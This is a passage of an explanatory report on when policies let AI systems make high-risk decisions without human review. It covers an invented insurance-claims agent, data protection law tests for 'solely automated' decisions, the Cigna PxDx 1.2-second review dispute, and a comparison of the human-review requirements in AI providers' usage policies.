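# Human review of high-risk AI decisions: when company policies allow full autonomy, and the controls they require instead

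## The rule and the terms it uses

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or an insurance payment. A wrong decision can seriously harm a person, and many companies have internal policies that limit how much an AI system may decide by itself. These policies usually require a person to review the decision, or at least to have the power to change or stop it. A company that wants a system to decide alone needs an exception and other controls to replace human oversight.

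In its general form the rule runs:

> An AI system may not make a fully autonomous decision in a high-risk context unless a law requires the automation or the client has explicitly authorised it. If either exception applies, the company must have compensating controls in place.

A decision is fully autonomous if no one meaningfully reviews it before it takes effect and no one can override it in time. Overriding a decision means changing, reversing or stopping it, which takes authority as well as time. A context is high-risk if a wrong decision can seriously harm a person's health, safety, rights, livelihood or access to essential services. Compensating controls are safeguards that a company accepts in place of a required one it cannot apply, because it judges that they give comparable protection. Kill switches, audit logs and reviews after the decision are the usual candidates.

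This wording combines clauses from different policies, and no published policy appears to contain the whole rule in one clause. The prohibition is easy to find. For example, *Responsible AI*, the policy of a small firm called RiskMetrica, has it in a list of prohibited uses. Transilience's *Policy Responsible AI* includes controls such as an off switch and a log of all AI activity, but those clauses don't link them to any exception. The exceptions have the least support in published policies. Innowise's *AI policy* has something close to them, a sentence giving the law and the project agreement precedence where they assign different responsibilities, but it concerns who is responsible for what and doesn't mention dropping human review.

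### A claims agent and the four parties around it

Suppose a services firm runs an AI agent to settle claims for a client, an insurer. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task over several steps and can act on other systems, such as by updating a database or making a payment. This agent settles 10,000 claims a day and decides 4% of them wrongly. Each error costs £800 on average. These figures are invented.

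On these figures, the agent makes 400 wrong decisions a day, at a daily cost of £320,000, or £32 per claim when averaged over all claims. A flawless human check of every claim could therefore save at most £32 a claim. The average doesn't show who bears the loss. The insurer loses money when the agent pays too much, but if the agent wrongly refuses to pay for a burnt kitchen, the loss falls on the claimant, who may be much less able to bear it.

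Four parties have a stake in these decisions. The provider builds the AI, and the deployer, in the example the services firm, uses it. The client buys the service, and the affected person is the person the decision is about, here the claimant. Real supply chains are longer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates model developers, platform providers, system providers and toolmakers from the deployer and the end users, and notes that one organisation may fill several of these roles.

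Companies do not agree on the labels either. Innowise, a software services company, calls its client the deployer and itself the provider. Laws and contracts attach obligations to these labels, so if the firm in the example used them as Innowise does, the insurer would carry the deployer's duties even though the firm's own staff run the agent. By function, the party that operates the agent is the deployer, whatever the contract calls it. The claimant has a contract with the insurer but not with the services firm, and usually has no say in whether a human looks at the claim.

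### What a company policy can and cannot do

A company AI policy is an internal document in which management sets out how people may build, buy and use AI on the company's behalf. It binds them through their employment or their contracts. LTG, a learning-technology company, applies its *AI Policy* (2026) to employees, contractors and vendors, and to both client-facing and internal systems. Public bodies write such policies too. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, extends its *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025) to third parties who work for it under contract, unless the contract specifies otherwise. Breaches of the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) of Firstsource, an outsourcing company, can end in dismissal.

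Law differs from company policy in who makes it and who can set it aside. Firstsource staff may ask two named senior officers for exceptions to the company's policy, but no company officer can grant an exception to a statute. Management can also rewrite a policy when it likes, whereas a company that dislikes a law has to lobby or litigate. A claimant whom the agent has treated badly can rarely enforce the insurer's or the firm's internal rules, though the same facts may give grounds for a legal complaint. To help people in this position, *Govern*, part of the voluntary guidance on managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations give affected people a way to contest a system's outcomes.

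Company rules are harder to distinguish from legal duties when a company copies legislation into its policy. Firstsource's policy, for example, repeats duties from the European Union's AI Act: deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, and must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Where the Act applies, those duties would still bind the company if it removed them from its policy. A company can, however, withdraw a ban on fully autonomous decisions that goes beyond the law.

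### Which decisions are high-risk

*Responsible Use and Development of AI*, from the services company Wipro, treats a use of AI as high-risk if the system makes an important decision about someone or has a real influence on it. Its examples include insurance, so the claims agent qualifies. A system that only recommended a payment to a human claims handler would also qualify, since a recommendation can influence the outcome. A use of AI can therefore be high-risk without being fully autonomous, and the general rule applies only when it is both.

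For less obvious cases, Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) asks organisations to weigh the probability of harm against its severity in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. An online shop that recommends food may often guess wrong, but the customer decides whether to buy, so the severity is low and the shop needs no human to check the recommendations. The commission adds that other factors may count, including whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. The number of decisions alone doesn't determine whether a system needs human review, because a system can make millions of decisions a day that matter little to anyone.

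A company can face both kinds of decision in a single chat window. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compare a chatbot that helps a customer find a form with one that approves a reimbursement. Involving a human in the search for a form would only slow it down, since a customer who gets the wrong one can ask again, but a human may well be needed to approve the reimbursement.

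### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's place in an automated process in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The three positions were already common in debates about weapons by 2012, when Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* sorted military robots by whether they needed a human command to fire, fired under the supervision of an operator who could override them, or fired with no human input. Lawyers still use these terms for weapons, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) applies them to the control of nuclear weapons. Company policies and official guidance now also use them for civilian systems.

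With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. PDPC gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final diagnosis. For the claims agent, a handler would have to approve each payment and each refusal.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Cruise control works this way, holding the car's speed until the driver brakes. The commission's example is satellite navigation, where the driver can change the route during the trip, but it fits less well because the driver also picks the route at the start and makes every turn. A supervisor would be on the loop if they watched the agent's settlements on a screen and could hold a payment before it left the account.

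With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees the decision as it is carried out or can override it. Product suggestions in an online shop work this way, as does trip allocation at Grab, a ride-hailing company in Singapore that PDPC describes. Grab had to make more than 5,000 allocations a minute, which no human staff could review, and a poor allocation did little or no harm to life. Neither reason for full autonomy applies to the claims agent. It handles 10,000 claims a day, or about seven a minute, which a large enough staff could review, and a wrong refusal can do real damage.

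"Human in the loop" can be confusing because, as Dinstein and Kim point out, people also use it for human supervision of an AI system's development, such as its training. For this rule, only oversight during operation counts, specifically before a decision takes effect. An engineer who tested the claims agent in March is therefore not in the loop for a claim it settles in June. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, focuses on the same period in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because an operator can still prevent the harm then.

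Fully autonomous decisions include more than those made with the human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch called a weapon fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of human control. Supervision of the claims agent could be that limited. At seven claims a minute, one person has under nine seconds for each, and a supervisor who lets every claim through at that pace hasn't reviewed any of them.

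AI agents complicate the scheme because one task involves many steps. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the person and the agent work together, and the person approves significant steps and can take over at any time. In the third, approval is required only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, and for failures. In the fourth, the person only observes, and the organisation may audit the agent's actions afterwards. An observer who can only read the record the next day is not a human on the loop, because they cannot override anything in time. Under a payment threshold, large claims have a human in the loop and small ones may have none. The same agent can therefore make both reviewed and fully autonomous decisions, a difference that a policy classifying whole systems will not capture.

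### The exceptions and the origin of "compensating control"

The first exception depends on a legal mandate, which is a law that requires the company to automate a decision. A law that merely permits automation does not count, because the company can obey it and keep its reviewer. The second depends on client authorisation, which is a client's explicit, documented agreement that a named system may decide without human review. General consent to the use of AI is not enough. Wipro, for example, bars AI from client work unless the client has approved it or the contract allows it. An insurer that gave such approval would have agreed to the use of an AI agent, but not yet to letting it decide claims without a claims handler.

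The safeguards that the rule requires in return are called compensating controls, a term from auditing and information security. Auditors like to divide a task between people so that no one can hide their own error or fraud, but small organisations often lack the staff to do this. Law Insider's *Compensating controls Sample Clauses* includes a stock-keeping clause that offers an alternative. Under the clause, a separate unit should write the reports on goods received, so that storeroom staff do not control the reports used to check their records. Where no separate inspection unit exists, the purchase order and the vendor's delivery receipt can together be used instead.

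NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* defines the term as controls that replace those in NIST's baseline lists for information systems and "provide equivalent or comparable protection". The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which sets requirements for protecting card data, includes a more detailed appendix on compensating controls. According to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, a business may use them only when legitimate and documented technical or business constraints prevent it from meeting a requirement as stated, and the control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement. The typical case, according to the council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, is an old system that nobody can update. The council also bars businesses from using a compensating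 control to excuse, after the event, a requirement they simply missed.

A legal mandate fits this model well. The company has a real constraint because it cannot both obey the law and keep a human veto. Client authorisation fits badly, since the insurer in the example may prefer faster or cheaper settlements, but nothing prevents the services firm from employing claims handlers. *All About INFI*, a set of training slides by card council staff members O'Connor and Bloomfield, addresses almost exactly this situation: "Business convenience to please the customers is not a 'constraint'". The council has a separate procedure, the customised approach, for businesses that could meet a requirement but choose to meet it differently. This procedure has its own documentation and validation (PCI Security Standards Council, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*).

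The card standard does not govern AI policies, and NIST's shorter definition does not mention constraints. Under either exception, a company can therefore call its safeguards compensating controls in NIST's sense. It would still have to show that they protect the claimant about as well as a competent claims handler would.

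## What counts as a fully autonomous decision

A company needs an exception to the general rule only for fully autonomous decisions, so it matters which human actions count as review. If four claims handlers each click "approve" 2,500 times a day, the firm could claim that none of the agent's 10,000 daily decisions is autonomous. Legislators and courts have had to deal with such claims because data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes a decision about them. Their tests don't govern how companies word their policies, but they are the most developed account of what a person has to do for a decision to count as reviewed.

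### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, its first paragraph has three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The second paragraph lists exceptions for contracts, laws and consent.

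The condition about effects concerns what is at stake, and a refused loan meets it. It roughly matches "high-risk" in a company policy, but some low-risk decisions also meet it. Cancelling a £5 subscription, for example, has a legal effect but is unlikely to do anyone serious harm. The other two conditions determine whether a decision is autonomous. Neither mentions AI, so a spreadsheet formula that rejects applicants can meet them as easily as a language model can.

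The word "solely" is easy to evade if read literally. An employer could have someone press a key before each rejection goes out, then argue that the processing was no longer solely automated. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains "automated" as "without human intervention", but that doesn't settle the matter, because pressing a key is a kind of intervention. The word "decision" is similarly open to dispute, because often one organisation's software produces a number, another's staff act on it, and each can say that the other decided.

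### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced that second problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and passes the score to lenders. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent choice.

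The CJEU disagreed, ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The judges relied on the referring German court's description, in which a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and did not investigate how bank staff used the scores. On that description, Law360 explains, human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. The case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

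The duties under Article 22 therefore apply to the maker of the score as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Suppose the claims agent only sent the insurer a fraud score, and the insurer's handlers refused nearly every claim with a high one. On the court's reasoning, the score would be the decision, even if the contract described the agent as "decision support".

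"Draws strongly" is a vague test, however, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the humans are passive. The claims agent decides 4% of claims wrongly. A flawless handler who studied every file would therefore agree with it 96% of the time, and so might a handler who studied none and overrode 4% of its decisions at random. To tell them apart, someone has to check which decisions each handler overrode and what each did before deciding.

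### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, dates the change to 5 February 2026. Under this wording, a decision can still be solely automated if an employee merely presses a key, but the test now depends on what counts as "meaningful".

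The regulator, the ICO, updated its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on 31 March. The guidance lists criteria for meaningful review, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, including that the reviewer has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement, because that happens before any real decision. An article on recruitment from the legal publisher Chambers adds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

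The draft may still change. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Organisations seem to need one. In the impact assessment accompanying the draft, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

California's privacy regulator approved rules on automated decision-making technology on 24 July 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler (2025), a law firm, expected them to take effect from 1 January 2026. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". According to the definition quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant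 information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Kegler Brown points out that if any of these is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement.

California's definition is the most precise of the three, and a company could copy it into a policy almost unchanged. But it came from proposals that the regulator simplified in May 2025 after broad criticism, and Faegre Drinker notes that the result covers fewer activities than the earlier draft. A business is also exempt from the rules if its reviewer qualifies, which gives it a reason to exaggerate how well its reviewers meet the standard.

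### Five questions to ask of any decision

Together, the legal tests amount to five questions about the person who is supposed to oversee the decision. The table shows where each question comes from and how a handler overseeing the claims agent could fail it.

| Question | Source | How a claims handler could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person act before the decision takes effect? | UK draft guidance and commentary on it | The handler sees the refusal after the letter has gone out |
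| What information do they have? | California's rules | The handler sees the proposed payment but not the claim file |
| Are they competent to judge the decision? | California's rules, UK draft guidance | The handler doesn't know what the insurance policy excludes |
| Do they have the authority to change it? | California's rules, UK commentary | The handler can only add a comment |
| Do they have enough time? | Implied by California's requirement to analyse the output | The handler has a few seconds |

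The five questions apply both to a handler who approves each claim and to a supervisor who watches the system. If no one passes all five, the decision is fully autonomous. This test is stricter than the literal meaning of "solely", and it follows California in treating one failure as enough to disqualify a reviewer. A well-informed and competent handler therefore fails the test if they have no power to change a refusal.

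How many documents a reviewer sees and how long a review lasts are matters of degree. No statute discussed here sets a minimum for either, and a fixed one would probably be too high for some decisions and too low for others. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on automated decisions in the UK, calls for human review that is timely, meaningful, competent and "more than a token gesture". Those criteria are easy to accept in general, but people disagree about whether a particular review was a token gesture. The best-documented example is a dispute over American health insurance claims.

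### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna did this for some claims. Software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed treatment necessary. If so, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

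According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. The medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases.

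Cigna disputes this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* reports that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that the company automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Patients have already had the treatment when the claim is reviewed, and the treating doctor can resubmit a denied bill with a different diagnosis code. The company describes the software as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI.

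Most of these points concern how much harm the system could do, so they would matter in deciding whether the use is high-risk. They are little help in determining whether a doctor reviewed the denials. We can't infer anything about the other 6% of claims from the fact that 94% were paid automatically. The argument that PxDx isn't AI wouldn't help Cigna under a test like Article 22, though it might under a company policy that covers only AI systems. In its court filings, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

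Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit. The company says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. If so, they had some of the information they needed, but the filing doesn't say how long they took. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He defended the practice on grounds of cost, because manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

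The lawsuit is *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, which patients filed in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors' use of the software kept its promise that a medical director would decide. The judge found that this reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that it conflicted with the insurance plan's plain language. He also considered California's requirement that a licensed professional make such decisions, and said that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

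At this stage of a case, an American court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long anyone spent on an insurance claim. The judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients had never had an insurance claim go through PxDx, because Cigna offered evidence of this and they offered none against it. The other three could proceed with a claim that Cigna breached its duties as administrator of their plans, and two of them could also proceed with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

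Neither side has yet had to prove its version at trial. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the parties proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. By the time of the filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were sharing witnesses with a second PxDx suit in Connecticut. Healthcare Dive reported that Cigna has called that suit "baseless". The documents and witnesses may show what a medical director did with each claim. For now, the 1.2-second figure comes from internal spreadsheets, and Cigna disputes it.

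### How many reviewers 10,000 claims need

A company doesn't need a lawsuit to find out whether its own reviewers have enough time. Suppose that the services firm in the example assigns four reviewers to the claims agent, each working an eight-hour shift without a break. Together they have

> 4 × 8 × 3,600 = 115,200 seconds,

or 11.5 seconds for each of the day's 10,000 claims. That is almost ten times as long as the figure in the Cigna case. It is still too short to read a claimant's account of a kitchen fire, look at the photographs and check what the policy excludes.

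If a proper review takes five minutes, the firm needs 50,000 minutes of review a day, which is about 833 hours, or roughly 104 reviewers. Needing that many reviewers can lead companies to ask for an exception, but the cost isn't prohibitive on this example's invented figures. At £30 an hour, the reviewers would cost £25,000 a day, while the agent's errors cost £320,000. Each error costs £800, so the reviewers would pay for themselves by preventing 32 of the 400 daily errors. Experiments on human reviewers are needed to find out whether they would catch that many.

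The firm's four reviewers can reasonably spend more time on some claims than others, since many are simple. At five minutes per claim, they can review 384 claims in a day. Those 384 decisions have a human in the loop, and the remaining 9,616 are fully autonomous unless someone else can override them in time. If the reviewers instead click through all 10,000, the firm gets a record of 10,000 approvals and perhaps no review at all. Reporting 384 reviewed claims is a more honest description of the oversight, and the firm can use that figure to work out how many decisions need an exception.

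### Harder cases

Bulk approval can involve meaningful human review. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and 300 passengers claim the same fixed compensation. A handler who confirms the cancellation and checks the passenger list has examined the facts that settle all 300 claims, and can approve them together. Bulk approval fails when the claims differ in ways that matter and the handler can't see the differences. Former Cigna doctors complained of a similar problem to ProPublica, saying that the claims routed for denial lacked basic information about the patient.

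A recruitment tool can be autonomous for some applicants and not for others. Edwin Coe calls software that screens CVs a textbook case of automated decision-making. If the tool removes 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the remaining 100 CVs, no one has reviewed the 900 rejections, even though the company could truthfully say that a human makes every hiring decision. Those rejections are the decisions most likely to hurt somebody.

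Some systems announce a decision and then wait, so that a person can veto it. The delay counts as having a human on the loop only for decisions that a competent person could examine, and had time to examine, before it ended. Suppose an agent works through the night and holds each refusal for an hour before sending it. If the supervisor starts at nine, a refusal issued at two in the morning takes effect before anyone could have seen it. A supervisor who is on duty but sees only the day's totals could stop the whole system if refusals suddenly doubled, but would have no reason to pick out the one refusal that was wrong.

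People disagree more about whether fixed rules make fully autonomous decisions. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant who scores below 600 and has a clerk enter the refusals. These refusals are fully autonomous, even though a person types them. The clerk acts before the refusal takes effect, and may have the file, the competence and enough time to review it, but has no authority to accept someone who scores 590. One could argue that the decision is still human because managers chose the threshold and anyone can predict the outcome. But the managers chose it before this person applied, and the ICO's draft guidance excludes designers for that reason. A predictable rule may still be safer than an opaque model, which is a reason to require less of it in return for an exception.

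AI agents create a version of the SCHUFA problem inside a single system. To settle a claim for a burnt kitchen, an agent might read the claim form, look up the policy, classify the cause of the fire, calculate the payment and draft a letter. If the policy excludes negligence, classifying the cause as negligence reduces the payment to zero and determines what the letter says. A handler who approves the letter has checked only its wording. To review the decision, the handler would have to see the classification and the evidence for it, and be able to change the classification.

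Payment thresholds, which IMDA gives as an example of when an agent should need approval, don't cover refusals, because a refusal involves no payment. A rule that sends every payment above £5,000 to a human protects the insurer from overpaying but lets the agent refuse claims without review, which is the claimant's main risk. The claims agent should also need approval for refusals and large reductions.

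The last difficult case is a decision that a person can override only after the harm. ProPublica's main example was Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The reviewer was competent and had the file, the authority and enough time to override the decision, but did so only because van Terheyden kept contesting the refusal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

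Under the five questions, the later reversal doesn't count as human involvement in his original denial. The law supports the same conclusion. LOTI and Shoosmiths distinguish two roles of human review in the UK. It helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and data protection law can also require an organisation to provide it. People have a right to human intervention because a solely automated decision has been made about them, so the intervention can't show that the decision wasn't solely automated.

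Human review counts as timely only if it happens before the decision takes effect, rather than before it causes harm, because the firm knows when a refusal goes out but usually doesn't know when it starts to hurt the claimant. One claimant can wait a month for the money, and another has to pay a builder that afternoon. This may seem too strict for a reversible decision, since a claimant loses very little if the agent wrongly refuses a claim at noon and a handler corrects it at one. A firm that wants the handler's review to count can hold the letter until the handler has read the file.

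## What published company policies require

Rules on human review appear in two kinds of company document. AI model providers publish usage policies, which customers must accept to use their models. Companies that use AI write internal policies for their staff. If the services firm in the example builds its claims agent on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, it has to follow Anthropic's usage policy as well as its own rules.

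The two newest provider policies are Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November. Older ones are Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Cohere's *Usage Policy* (2024) and version 2.0 of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* (April 2025). Wipro's internal policy, revised in April 2026, shows how a services firm handles high-risk AI decisions.

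| Company | Who must review | When, and with what power | Areas covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one | Before the advice or decision goes out, with authority to change it | Eleven, each with a list of decisions | General information, fixed rules, some wholly favourable decisions |
| OpenAI | A human, not defined further | Not stated | Twelve examples, including insurance, migration and critical infrastructure | Steps with no material effect on a person |
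| Google | A human supervisor, not defined further | Not stated | Seven examples, including insurance and social welfare | Decisions with no material detrimental impact on individual rights |
| Microsoft | A human with "appropriate" oversight | For autonomous systems, while they run, with power to intervene | Any use with serious consequences for a person | Uses without such consequences |
| Cohere | No reviewer mentioned | Not stated | Automated determinations in eight example areas | Back-office uses, such as summarising documents |
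| Wipro | "Authorized personnel" | Before anyone decides or relies on the output; power to change it not stated | Six restricted areas, plus other high-risk uses | Uses with no real influence on important decisions about people |

### Anthropic's eleven areas

Anthropic requires human review of any "High-risk AI Recommendation", meaning a recommendation its products make in one of eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status, which includes immigration and civil disputes. Anthropic specifies which decisions count in each area. Insurance decisions include pricing a policy, deciding a claim and refusing to renew. Employment decisions include ranking job applicants and setting a worker's shifts.

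The rule applies to recommendations, so the services firm can't avoid it by arguing that its agent only advises and the insurer decides. Anthropic also lists producing a credit score for a lending decision, an activity that SCHUFA said involved no decision.

A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before the company passes it on as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. The company must also tell the affected person that AI was involved, but it doesn't have to name the model or offer an appeal.

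Anthropic's rule explicitly covers three of the five questions that decide whether a human has reviewed a decision: when the reviewer acts, whether they are competent and whether they can change the outcome. What the reviewer must see and how much time they need depend on the word "meaningfully", which Anthropic doesn't define. A firm could give an experienced claims handler full authority and 11.5 seconds per claim. It would be hard to call that a meaningful review, but it wouldn't clearly break the rule, because Anthropic sets no minimum time.

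Anthropic doesn't require a human reviewer when Claude carries out a decision that a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without exercising any judgement about the individual. A bank could therefore have Claude refuse every loan applicant who scores below 600 without anyone reviewing the refusals, even though they are fully autonomous in the sense used here. A fixed rule is easy to inspect in advance, but that doesn't help an applicant whom the rule treats badly.

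Anthropic also excludes internal research, summaries and analysis that fall short of the final recommendation. If the agent only summarises each claim file and a handler decides the claim, the summary needs no separate review. But if the summary leaves out the photograph that shows how the fire started, even a careful handler may refuse a valid claim. A firm that relies on this exclusion should make sure its handlers can open the original file.

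In policing and criminal justice, Anthropic prohibits customers from using its products to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release early, even if a human reviews those decisions.

### Paying a claim and refusing one

Anthropic waives its human review requirement for four kinds of decision if the outcome is "wholly favorable" to the person and the law permits it. The four are paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions still requires human review.

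The claims agent may therefore pay a claim in full by itself, but a handler must review any refusal or reduction. If the agent pays 7,000 of its 10,000 daily claims in full and refuses or reduces the other 3,000 (these figures are also invented), the 3,000 reviews take 250 hours at five minutes each. That is about 31 reviewers' work, instead of the roughly 104 needed to review everything. At £30 an hour, the daily cost falls from £25,000 to £7,500.

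Anthropic doesn't say whether a payment counts as full when the agent has deducted an excess, the first part of a loss that the policyholder bears. Many home insurance policies have one. If repairing the kitchen costs £6,000 and the excess is £250, the agent pays £5,750. Read literally, that is a reduced amount, and a handler would have to review nearly every payment under such policies. It seems more sensible to treat a payment as full if it includes everything the insurance policy covers. Anthropic also doesn't address claimants who ask for too little. Someone who claims £2,000 when the insurance policy would have paid £3,000 gets the full amount they asked for, but £1,000 less than they could have received.

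The main argument for treating payments and refusals differently is that a wrong refusal hurts the claimant, who had no say in how the firm set up the agent, while a wrong payment costs the insurer, which can add checks if it wants them. Suppose 250 of the agent's 400 daily errors are payments it shouldn't have made, at the same average cost of £800, for a total of £200,000 a day. Reviewing all 7,000 full payments would cost £17,500, so the review would pay for itself if it caught 22 of the 250. The insurer has good reason to buy that review without being told to, but much less reason to buy one for refusals, because a wrong refusal saves it money, at least until the claimant complains.

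Another argument for approving claims automatically is speed, since a claimant with a burnt kitchen gains nothing from waiting for a handler to confirm that the insurer should pay. If Cigna's PxDx system had run on Claude, Anthropic's current policy would have allowed the automatic payments but required a meaningful review of the denials.

Paying claims in full without human review can hurt other policyholders, because an insurer can recover the cost of wrong payments by raising premiums. Those customers had no more say in the agent's design than the claimant did. If people learn that nobody checks full payments, they will design false claims to get them, and a forged invoice that gets past the agent once may work many more times. A mistaken payment can also hurt the person who receives it. A public agency that overpays a benefit may demand the money back months later, after the recipient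 has spent it on rent.

On balance, the distinction is sound for its stated purpose of protecting individuals, but it does not ensure that automatic payments are accurate. An insurer that adopts it still needs to check large payments and groups of suspiciously similar claims. A public agency should consider what happens to people it has overpaid before it relies on the exclusion.

Approving a loan, a job application or a tenancy isn't among the four decisions, even though the applicant would usually welcome it. Anthropic doesn't say why, but it may be because these approvals can also do harm. A borrower may be unable to repay the loan, and an employer who picks one candidate turns down the others.

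### OpenAI's move from decisions to actions

OpenAI prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The previous version, OpenAI (2025), used "decisions" instead of "actions". The new term covers not only decisions but also steps such as making a transaction or submitting a form, if they materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similarly important interests.

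The change matters most for AI agents. An agent that files someone's visa application doesn't decide whether to grant the visa, so under the old wording its operator could argue that no human had to look at the form. Under the new wording, the submission itself can require review, which makes sense because a wrong date on the form could lead to a refusal. In the claims example, reporting a claimant to a fraud database would probably require review too, even if the agent had not yet decided the claim.

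OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement, and separately not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions. OpenAI's general policy now covers transactions too. It also introduces its list of areas with "such as", where the previous version just listed thirteen, so a customer can no longer assume that an area is exempt because OpenAI hasn't named it.

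OpenAI describes the change as a clarification, but doesn't define human review, the central requirement, or specify what the reviewer must know, when they must act or whether they can change the decision. It is slightly more specific about tailored advice that requires a licence. Anyone who builds a tool that gives others such advice must involve a licensed professional appropriately.

OpenAI's policy also doesn't exclude favourable decisions. A £6,000 payment for a kitchen materially affects the claimant, so on a literal reading a human must review it. The services firm might then need about 31 reviewers if it built the agent on Claude and closer to 104 if it used an OpenAI model. OpenAI may not intend this, since it would be odd to call a payment in full high-stakes. A firm that wants to leave favourable decisions unreviewed should ask OpenAI first.

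### Google, Microsoft and Cohere

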